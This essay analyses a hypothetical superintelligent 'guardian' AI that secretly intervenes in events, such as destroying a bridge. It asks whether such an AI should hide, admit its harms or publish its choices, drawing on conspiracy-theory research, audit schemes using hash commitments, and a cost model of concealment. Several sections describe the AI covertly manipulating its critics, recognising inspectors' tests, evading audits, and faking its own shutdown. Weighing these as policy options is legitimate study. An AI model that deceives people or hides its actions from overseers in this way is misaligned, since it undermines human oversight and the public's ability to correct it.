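Since people in the COVID-19 experiment were more open to a chatbot they took for a person, a guardian would have a reason to hide who was speaking. In *Conspiracy Theories* (2009), Harvard law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule proposed something similar for governments. They argued that people who believe conspiracy theories may treat an official rebuttal as further proof of the plot, and that they hear too little from people who disagree. They suggested "cognitive infiltration", in which government agents or their allies would join the groups where such theories spread and raise doubts.

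*Conspiracy Theories and Stylized Facts* (2011) agrees with critics who call Sunstein and Vermeule's proposal outrageous and anti-democratic, and argues that the reasoning behind it is also flawed. In *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, Coady (2018) objects that the two shift between meanings of "conspiracy theory", which lets them write as if all such theories were false, unjustified and harmful. He points out that the public often benefits when somebody exposes a real conspiracy. His objection would be especially strong against a guardian, because some of the accusations against it would be true and its infiltrators would presumably argue against those too.

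The later experiments with AI also weaken the case for disguise. Many believers changed their minds in conversation even when they knew the AI was trying to persuade them.

Discovery would make matters worse. Suppose a group believes that the guardian destroyed the bridge and is covering it up, and a friendly member who keeps defending the engineers' report turns out to be the guardian. The group still has no proof that the guardian destroyed the bridge, but it now has proof that the guardian secretly manipulates its accusers, which was half of the theory. Members could also reasonably think that an innocent guardian would have had less reason to manipulate them.

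Sunstein and Vermeule recognised that, if infiltration became known, people might suspect honest doubters of working for the government. A guardian would make this much worse because it could pose as any number of people at once. If ten strangers study the engineers' report and separately find it convincing, their agreement is normally evidence that the report is right. But if one guardian might have written all ten opinions, together they may be no better evidence than a single opinion. Covert correction reveals nothing about the guardian's other operations, but it gives the guardian another operation to hide.

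### Admitting the bad news

A guardian could instead admit that it sometimes harms people, without saying when. Research on vaccines suggests that this would make its actions less popular but might increase trust in it.

In 2021 the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues published experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Open statements about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take the vaccine, and led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

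People's own accounts also support this. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccine. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% felt key information had been missing. They may have been wrong about what changed their minds, and the survey did not cover people who accepted the vaccine without hesitation.

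The guardian could do the equivalent of listing side effects by announcing, for example, that it causes about one serious bridge collapse in a thousand, that its judgement sometimes fails, and that it will not explain individual cases. This would give away little, because enemies would learn roughly how often it acts but not where.

The comparison with vaccines is limited because people who learn about a side effect can refuse the injection, but nobody could refuse the guardian. News that the guardian kills people on purpose might also frighten them more than news that a vaccine can cause a fever. And if admitting faults raises trust, a deceptive guardian would admit some too. It could confess to one collapse in a thousand when the true figure was one in ten. People would have more reason to believe the figure if somebody else could check it.

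### An audit that publishes only a number

Independent inspectors could examine the guardian's records for a random sample of accidents and publish only the share the guardian had caused. By the earlier arithmetic, checking even 100 accidents could bring very different estimates of the intervention rate much closer together.

The inspectors would not publish their findings about individual accidents, because each one they cleared would make the others look more suspicious. Suppose the guardian caused one of 1,000 collapses. If inspectors publicly cleared the other 999, they would expose the one it caused. If they cleared only 900, reasonable suspicion of each of the remaining 100 would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

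The sample would also have to be large and varied. If the audit covered five failed dams and found one intervention, an enemy would have only five dams to investigate. A running total would be risky too, because if it rose just after inspectors had examined a particular bridge, people would connect the intervention to that bridge. An annual figure covering all kinds of serious accident would reveal much less. But the families of the forty dead would not learn from it whether the guardian had a part in their case, which may be almost all they care about.

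### What a sealed record can prove

Inspectors would need to know that the guardian had not rewritten its records after learning which accidents they had chosen. A cryptographic commitment can give them that assurance. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from its fingerprint.

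SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 64-character fingerprint of a file. Costello and colleagues included these fingerprints in their corrected archive, so anyone who downloads a file can recalculate its fingerprint and see whether the file has changed.

A guardian could use the same method without publishing the files:

1. For every serious accident on a public list, the guardian writes a record stating whether it was involved.
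2. It adds a long random number to each record, calculates the fingerprint and publishes it. Without the random number, an enemy could guess likely records, such as "not involved", and see which one produced the fingerprint.
3. After the fingerprints are public, a lottery picks the accidents to inspect.
4. The guardian gives the inspectors those records and their random numbers. They recalculate the fingerprints and compare them with the published ones.

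If a fingerprint matches, the inspectors have the record that the guardian sealed. They see only the records of accidents drawn in the lottery, so most operations stay secret even from them.

A very capable guardian might defeat an ordinary hash function by finding two files with the same fingerprint. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than fingerprints, and the method is safe only because nobody knows how to find them. Cryptographers can build commitments that would prevent the guardian from substituting a different record, however much computing power it had. These commitments must be at least as long as the records themselves, and they keep the records secret only if enemies cannot do a very hard calculation.

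No commitment can show that a record was true when the guardian wrote it. For example, if fingerprints of the debunking study's original data had been published in 2024, the files would have matched them perfectly, including the stray rows.

A commitment also cannot prove that the records are complete, because an operation that the guardian never recorded leaves no fingerprint to check. The public list of accidents helps a little, since the guardian must make a statement about each one. To hide its part in the bridge collapse, it would have to seal a false record, which a later leak could expose. But it could still leave out operations that did not cause an accident on the list, such as changing the result of an election.

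### Who could check a superintelligence?

The audit would work well if the guardian's records were honest, but it would be poor at catching lies. Suppose the guardian causes one accident in 1,000 and always records that it was not involved. Inspectors who check 100 accidents have only about a 10% chance of drawing even one false record. If they can recognise a false record 5% of the time, their chance of catching the guardian is:

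1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%

Checking 10,000 accidents would raise this to about 39%. Even 5% may be too high, because the inspectors would have to notice something wrong with physical evidence that a superintelligence had arranged.

Inspectors could do some of their work without matching the guardian's intelligence, since anyone with a computer can verify a fingerprint. They could also use another AI to look for lies. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants believed the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start after a second AI conversation corrected the false claims from the first. But the researchers controlled both conversations. An AI weaker than the guardian might miss its deceptions, and an equally capable one would itself need an audit.

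The inspectors could test the guardian by arranging harmless incidents whose causes they knew and checking what it recorded. But it might recognise the tests and tell the truth only about those incidents. Testing would be most useful before the guardian had power over anyone, when people could still refuse to give it any. Afterwards, the audit could continue only as long as the guardian allowed it. If it ended the audit, people would at least have good reason to be more suspicious.

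Some people would probably suspect the inspectors too. For them to be right, more people would have to be lying, so Keeley's argument about growing conspiracies would begin to count in the guardian's favour. The argument would be stronger if the inspectors came from rival countries, included known critics of the guardian, and changed every year. But honest inspectors could still all be misled by the same false or incomplete records, as the Warren Commission was.

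More inspectors would also make a leak more likely. If each of 30 inspectors had a 2% chance of revealing an operation in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 45%. The guardian could reduce the risk by showing each inspector only a few records, but then no inspector could look for patterns across all of them.

The inspectors would also spend months reading what the guardian had written and asking it questions. If a critic joined them and came back reassured, her former allies would have no way to tell whether she had seen good evidence or the guardian had talked her into trusting it.

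## What damage would the suspicion do, and which arrangement would do the most?

In experiments, reading about a conspiracy theory can make people trust institutions less and feel more powerless, but conspiracy beliefs seem to have only modest effects on what people do. Suspicion of an acknowledged guardian could cause this kind of damage every year. A hidden guardian would avoid the damage until it was discovered, but the discovery could do more harm than decades of suspicion.

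### Distrust that spreads

During the 2012 American election campaign, Jack Welch, a former chief executive of General Electric, claimed that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was manipulating economic data for political reasons. In *How exposure to conspiracy theories can reduce trust in government*, Einstein and Glick (2015) test how reading about such a claim affects people. They gave some participants a news article with good economic news, the accusation, and a calm rebuttal from a credible source.

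Readers of the article trusted a range of government institutions much less than people who had not seen the claim did, whichever party they supported. Trust fell even in institutions that had nothing to do with the job figures, although the article answered the accusation. An accusation against a guardian might do more damage, because nobody could rebut it convincingly.

Some readers had to say whether they believed the accusation before they answered questions about trust, and their trust did not fall. The question may have made them think harder about the accusation and notice its weaknesses. Someone who suspected a guardian of bringing down a bridge might still lose trust after thinking harder, because that accusation would have fewer weaknesses to notice.

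The experiment measured trust soon after people had read a single article. Einstein and Glick also warn in *Cynicism, Conspiracies, and Contemporaneous Conditions Moderating Experimental Treatment Effects* (2015) that information participants bring from the real world could change the results of such experiments. People who had heard accusations against a guardian all their lives might hardly react to another, though their trust might already be low.

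### Powerlessness and politics

In *The social consequences of conspiracism*, Jolley and Douglas (2014) asked 168 students at a British university to read an article arguing either that governments take part in secret plots, such as one to kill Princess Diana, or that they don't. The students then rated how likely they were to take political action over the next year, such as voting or giving money to a campaign. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 2.67 among those who read that governments take part in plots and 3.20 among those who read that they don't. Feelings of powerlessness statistically accounted for the difference.

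That study could not show which article had changed people's intentions. A second study, with 191 students, added a group that read nothing. Its conspiracy article claimed that climate change is a hoax. Political intentions averaged 2.62 among students who read this article, 3.14 among those who read nothing and 3.17 among those who read a refutation. The conspiracy theory had therefore made students less inclined to take part in politics, even though it did not directly accuse the government. It also made them less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

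Neither study found any effect on trust, which fits badly with Einstein and Glick's result. Jolley and Douglas suggested that the first article had accused too many different groups to lower trust in any one of them. But the second article was mostly about climate scientists, and it did not lower trust either. The effect on trust is therefore less certain than the job-figures experiment alone suggests.

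To measure powerlessness, the researchers asked people whether they agreed that a few powerful people run the world and "there is not much the little person can do about it". If nobody could overrule a guardian, it would be reasonable to agree with something like this. Some of the powerlessness would come from the guardian's power rather than its secrecy, so publishing its operations would not remove that part. A guardian whose existence was hidden would spare people the feeling, although they would be just as powerless.

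Other research has found that conspiracy theories can draw people into politics. *How conspiracy theories can stimulate political engagement* reports that Americans with more conspiracy beliefs were more politically active in 2012. It also describes two experiments in which a new conspiracy theory about the 2016 presidential primaries seemed to encourage people to take part.

One possible explanation is that people who suspect secret plots prefer different kinds of action. In two preregistered experiments with 194 and 402 people, *Resolving the puzzle of conspiracy worldview and political activism* found that people who imagined believing that secret plots govern the world became less willing to take part in ordinary politics and more willing to break the rules. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, gives the examples of voting and illegally blocking a public entrance, respectively.

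Of all these experiments, this one is closest to life under an acknowledged guardian. Part of what participants imagined would be true, since people would know that a hidden power shaped events and that voting could not remove it. However, the participants imagined plotters, who are usually malicious, and they only reported what they would do.

### Do people act on what they suspect?

Conspiracy beliefs seem to predict behaviour only weakly. *The role of conspiracy beliefs for COVID-19 health responses* (Bierwiaczonek, Gundersen and Kunst, 2022) combined 53 studies with 78,625 participants and found weak links between belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and how people responded to the disease. Lower trust may not change behaviour much either. Across dozens of studies, the correlation between trust in political institutions and voting is only about 0.06.

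The link with violence is more worrying. Thomas, Stothard and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,353 people in 21 countries for *Anti-immigration conspiracy beliefs are associated with endorsement of conventional and violent actions*. People who thought their government was using immigration to change the population against citizens' wishes were more committed to peaceful and violent action against immigration. The link was weaker in richer countries. But people who are already hostile to immigrants may be more likely to believe the theory, so the survey doesn't show that the belief caused the hostility. Thomas and colleagues also cite research that followed people over time in five democracies and found little sign that a general conspiracy mentality affected voting, protesting or going to rallies.

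The results may be mixed partly because people hold the same belief in different ways. Dolan (2026), in *The psychological factors associated with acting on a conspiracy theory*, reports three studies by the psychologists Javier Granados Samayoa and Dolores Albarracín. In one, 1,551 Americans said whether they believed that a "deep state" had worked illegally against Donald Trump, and three months later they reported their political activities. Believers had more favourable attitudes to political action if they were certain of the theory and thought it important, especially if they also found it useful for making decisions. These attitudes predicted what they did.

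By that account, suspicion of a guardian might often lead to no action. People would be certain the guardian existed and think it very important, but they could do little with the belief that it had destroyed a bridge. They could much more easily act on a belief that the local inspector was covering for it.

### When blaming plotters makes people more content

Conspiracy theories can also make people more satisfied with their society. Jolley, Douglas and Sutton (2018), in *Blaming a few bad apples to save a threatened barrel*, suggest that a theory that blames a small group of wrongdoers lets people keep believing that the system itself is sound.

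In one of their experiments, 159 British students read either that the United Kingdom was in decline or that it was doing fairly well. Some of them then read arguments that Princess Diana's death was not an accident. Everyone rated how fair and legitimate they found British society, from 1 to 9.

| What students read about the country | Satisfaction without the conspiracy theory | Satisfaction with the conspiracy theory |
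|---|---|---|
| It is in decline | 4.48 | 4.95 |
| It is doing fairly well | 4.81 | 4.68 |

The theory raised satisfaction among students who had read that the country was in decline. The small difference among the others could easily be due to chance.

In a further experiment, Jolley and colleagues told all 109 participants that the country was in decline. Those who also read about Diana were again more satisfied, and they blamed problems such as poverty and crime more on individuals and small groups and less on flaws in society. The researchers had excluded about a third of the original participants for reading too fast. Only one group had to read the long text about Diana, so the exclusions may have left the two groups differing in patience as well as in what they read. The researchers note that the effects were fairly small and that few participants were committed believers.

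Blaming a guardian would probably protect people's faith in their society only if they saw the guardian as an outsider. In an experiment with 616 people, a conspiracy theory about the US government made Chinese participants think better of their own system and Americans think worse of theirs. If people thought of the guardian as a foreign power, they might blame it when something went wrong and keep their confidence in courts and parliaments. If they thought of it as part of how their country was run, blaming it would lower their confidence in the whole system.

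### Inspections, excuses and attacks

None of these experiments involved a disaster that somebody had to investigate, but they suggest what could go wrong after one. In the gold-mining experiments, people learned less from a loss when a hidden agent might have caused it. A government might make the same adjustment after a collapse. Say that inspecting similar bridges would cost $10 million. It would prevent $12 million of damage if the collapse had revealed a common weakness, and nothing if the guardian had singled out this bridge. If *p* is the probability that the guardian was responsible, the inspection is worth the money only when:

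12 × (1 − p) > 10

This requires *p* to be below about 17%. A minister who knew nothing about the guardian's habits and set *p* at 50% would cancel the inspection, even if the guardian had nothing to do with the collapse.

The calculation exaggerates the danger for bridges, because corroded cables need replacing even if the guardian chose when one snapped. Engineers who found corrosion would still have good reason to look for it elsewhere. The suspicion would hinder learning more after accidents with no clear physical cause, such as an experienced pilot's inexplicable mistake. If investigators could never rule out the guardian's involvement, they would have less reason to keep looking for a flaw in the cockpit design.

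An official who had postponed repairs to the bridge could also blame the guardian. He would not have to prove that it was involved, since raising the possibility might be enough to spread the blame. The research on Princess Diana suggests that people might then become more content with the inspection system that had failed, which would make them less likely to demand changes to it. Voters do not always accept such excuses, though. Indira Gandhi's government lost the 1977 election despite her warnings about a foreign hand.

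The worst damage might fall on people whom others took for the guardian's helpers. People who could not punish the guardian could still find an inspector's address. The Taliban killed vaccinators in Pakistan after the CIA's fake vaccination drive, though most vaccinators had no connection with the agency. Even a very weak link between suspicion and violence would matter in a large population. If suspicion made one more person in a million willing to attack an inspector, a country of 50 million adults would have 50 more potential attackers. A survey of 4,000 people would almost certainly miss them.

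### How long would the secret have to last?

A guardian would cause none of this suspicion while its existence stayed secret. Whether secrecy is the better arrangement depends on how likely people are to discover the guardian and how much harm the discovery would do.

Let *b* be the extra harm that suspicion of an acknowledged guardian does each year. It excludes the harm from suspicion that would exist anyway, because people accuse governments, companies and minorities of secret plots whether or not a guardian has announced itself. Let *h* be the chance that someone discovers a hidden guardian in a given year. Discovery causes a one-off loss *L*, and from that year on people suspect the guardian as much as they would have suspected an acknowledged one, which causes harm of *b* a year.

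Consider any year that begins with the guardian still hidden. With probability 1 − *h* nobody discovers it, and concealment has saved *b*. With probability *h* somebody does, and concealment has cost *L*. The ordinary suspicion that begins in the year of discovery makes no difference to the comparison, since an acknowledged guardian would have caused it too. On average, concealment is therefore worse when:

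h × L > (1 − h) × b

or, dividing both sides by *h*:

L > b(1 − h)/h

A concealed guardian avoids suspicion for an average of (1 − *h*)/*h* years before it is discovered. If *E* is this average, the guardian has a 1 − *h* chance of getting through the first year undiscovered, and its prospects are then the same as at the start. So *E* = (1 − *h*)(1 + *E*), which gives *E* = (1 − *h*)/*h*. Concealment is worse if the loss from discovery exceeds the damage that suspicion would have done over that time.

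The last column below covers the case where, for 20 years after discovering they had been deceived, people would be twice as suspicious as those who had always known. That adds 20*b* to the harm from discovery, so *L* can be 20*b* smaller and still make concealment worse.

| Chance of discovery each year | Chance of staying hidden for 50 years | Concealment is worse if *L* exceeds | The same, with doubled suspicion for 20 years after discovery |
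|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 99 years of suspicion | 79 years |
| 2% | 36% | 49 years | 29 years |
| 5% | 8% | 19 years | Worse even if *L* is zero |
| 10% | 0.5% | 9 years | Worse even if *L* is zero |

If the extra suspicion never faded, and a year of harm in the distant future counted as much as one today, its harm would eventually outweigh any number of quiet years. Concealment would then be worse however small *L* was. Giving less weight to the future would limit this effect but would not change the original threshold, because the possible saving and the possible loss in each year come at the same time. But people might be grateful to learn that something had protected them for decades. They would then be less suspicious than if they had always known, and concealment would look better.

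These figures are illustrative, and no one has a good way to estimate *h*. If a superintelligence hid so well that its chance of discovery was one in 10,000 a year, *L* would have to exceed 9,999 years of suspicion to make concealment worse. But the chance might rise over time, for example if insurers noticed that catastrophes had become strangely rare, or if another AI system recognised the guardian's methods.

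### What people would have to reconsider

*L* is a single number in the model, but it would include many different losses. Some of it would be anger at the deception. The families of the forty people killed on the bridge had accepted, perhaps years earlier, that a cable corroded, and would now have to ask whether the guardian had chosen their relatives to die. Everyone else who had lost someone in an accident or an epidemic would have to ask the same question. About 60 million people die in the world each year, so if a guardian had hidden for 49 years, people could reinterpret nearly three billion deaths.

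Public decisions would be open to the same doubt. A maintenance manager jailed for neglecting the bridge could appeal. Losing candidates could say that the guardian had decided their elections, and historians could not be sure why any recent war had ended. Engineers might have based safety standards on failure records that the guardian had skewed by causing or preventing failures. Working out where the guardian had actually intervened would take years, and in many cases might be impossible.

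People would also have learned that a superintelligence could live among them unnoticed. Even if the guardian then promised to tell them everything, they could not easily rule out a second hidden superintelligence. And if the guardian depended on secrecy to stop dangerous people, its discovery might leave everyone less safe when they trusted it least.

*L* would therefore probably grow the longer the guardian stayed hidden. Suppose that each year in hiding adds the same amount, *g*, to the eventual loss. Discovery takes 1/*h* years on average, so the average loss is *g*/*h*. If discovery comes eventually and future harm counts as much as present harm, concealment is worse when:

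g/h > b(1 − h)/h

which simplifies to:

g > b(1 − h)

When *h* is small, 1 − *h* is close to 1, so concealment is worse if each hidden year adds at least roughly as much to the loss as the damage a year of open suspicion would have done. Hiding better hardly helps, because people who discover the guardian later have more to reconsider.

This result would not hold if people stopped caring about old events. Few people today would be distressed to learn that a guardian had sunk a ship in 1850. If *L* levelled off after two or three generations, a guardian that could hide for many centuries might do less harm than an acknowledged one.

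### Asimov's vanished guardians

In Isaac Asimov's novel *Second Foundation* (1953), a guardian moves from one arrangement to the other. The guardian is a secret group that can alter minds and is guiding the galaxy towards a new empire, following a plan that the mathematician Hari Seldon made centuries earlier. People on the planet Terminus know that the group exists, but not where it is or what it is doing. Some grow complacent because they expect it to rescue them, and others resent its control and try to destroy it. Both reactions threaten the plan, which works only if people don't take the plan into account when they act.

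The group responds by faking its own destruction. Fifty members volunteer to let their enemies on Terminus find and capture them, and the group leads those enemies to believe that the fifty were its only members. The rest continue their work in secret on another planet.

In the model, the group sacrifices fifty people to stop incurring *b* every year, and accepts some chance of discovery. If anyone did discover it, the loss would be larger than for a guardian that had always been hidden, because the group has also faked its own destruction. Announcing that it had disbanded would not have worked, since a group that meant to carry on in secret would have said the same. The people of Terminus are convinced because they think they defeated it themselves.

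Asimov's story can't show that the trick would work, because he decided that it did. He also thought of a way it could fail. In a later novel, *Foundation's Edge* (1982), a politician on Terminus notices that the plan is going too well and concludes that the group must have survived. A guardian that pretended to shut down might give itself away the same way if disasters remained as rare as before. It would have to let more of them happen to make its absence believable.

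### A guardian that publishes its choices

An open guardian could prevent some of the damage that suspicion does. Engineers could use its record to see which collapses they could learn from, and an official who had neglected a bridge could not blame the guardian if the record showed that it was not involved. The record would also clear innocent inspectors. But it might identify the people who really had helped, which would put them in more danger. The guardian could black out their names, but in the experiments with redacted documents, the redactions cancelled at least half the benefit of publishing.

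The families of people killed on the bridge would no longer wonder whether the guardian was responsible. If it had brought the bridge down to stop a deadly cargo, they would know it had killed their relatives deliberately. Many might accept the reason, but they could not check the guardian's forecast of how many people the cargo would have killed. With an acknowledged guardian, each family could at least hope the collapse had been an accident.

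People could also look for patterns across the entries. If the guardian more often sacrificed bridges in poor countries, perhaps because fewer vehicles used them, the record would show it, and the governments of those countries would have a stronger case than people who merely suspected the guardian. The guardian might change its policy in response. If it refused, those governments would have proof of unfair treatment and no way to end it.

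The longest part of an open guardian's record would cover the harms it had allowed. A superintelligence could probably prevent or delay many of the world's 60 million deaths a year, and a complete record would have to include its reason for allowing each of those deaths. A woman whose father died of a stroke might suspect that an acknowledged guardian could have warned him, while under an open guardian she could look up why it hadn't. An open guardian would do less damage than an acknowledged one only if people found most of these reasons easier to live with than not knowing.
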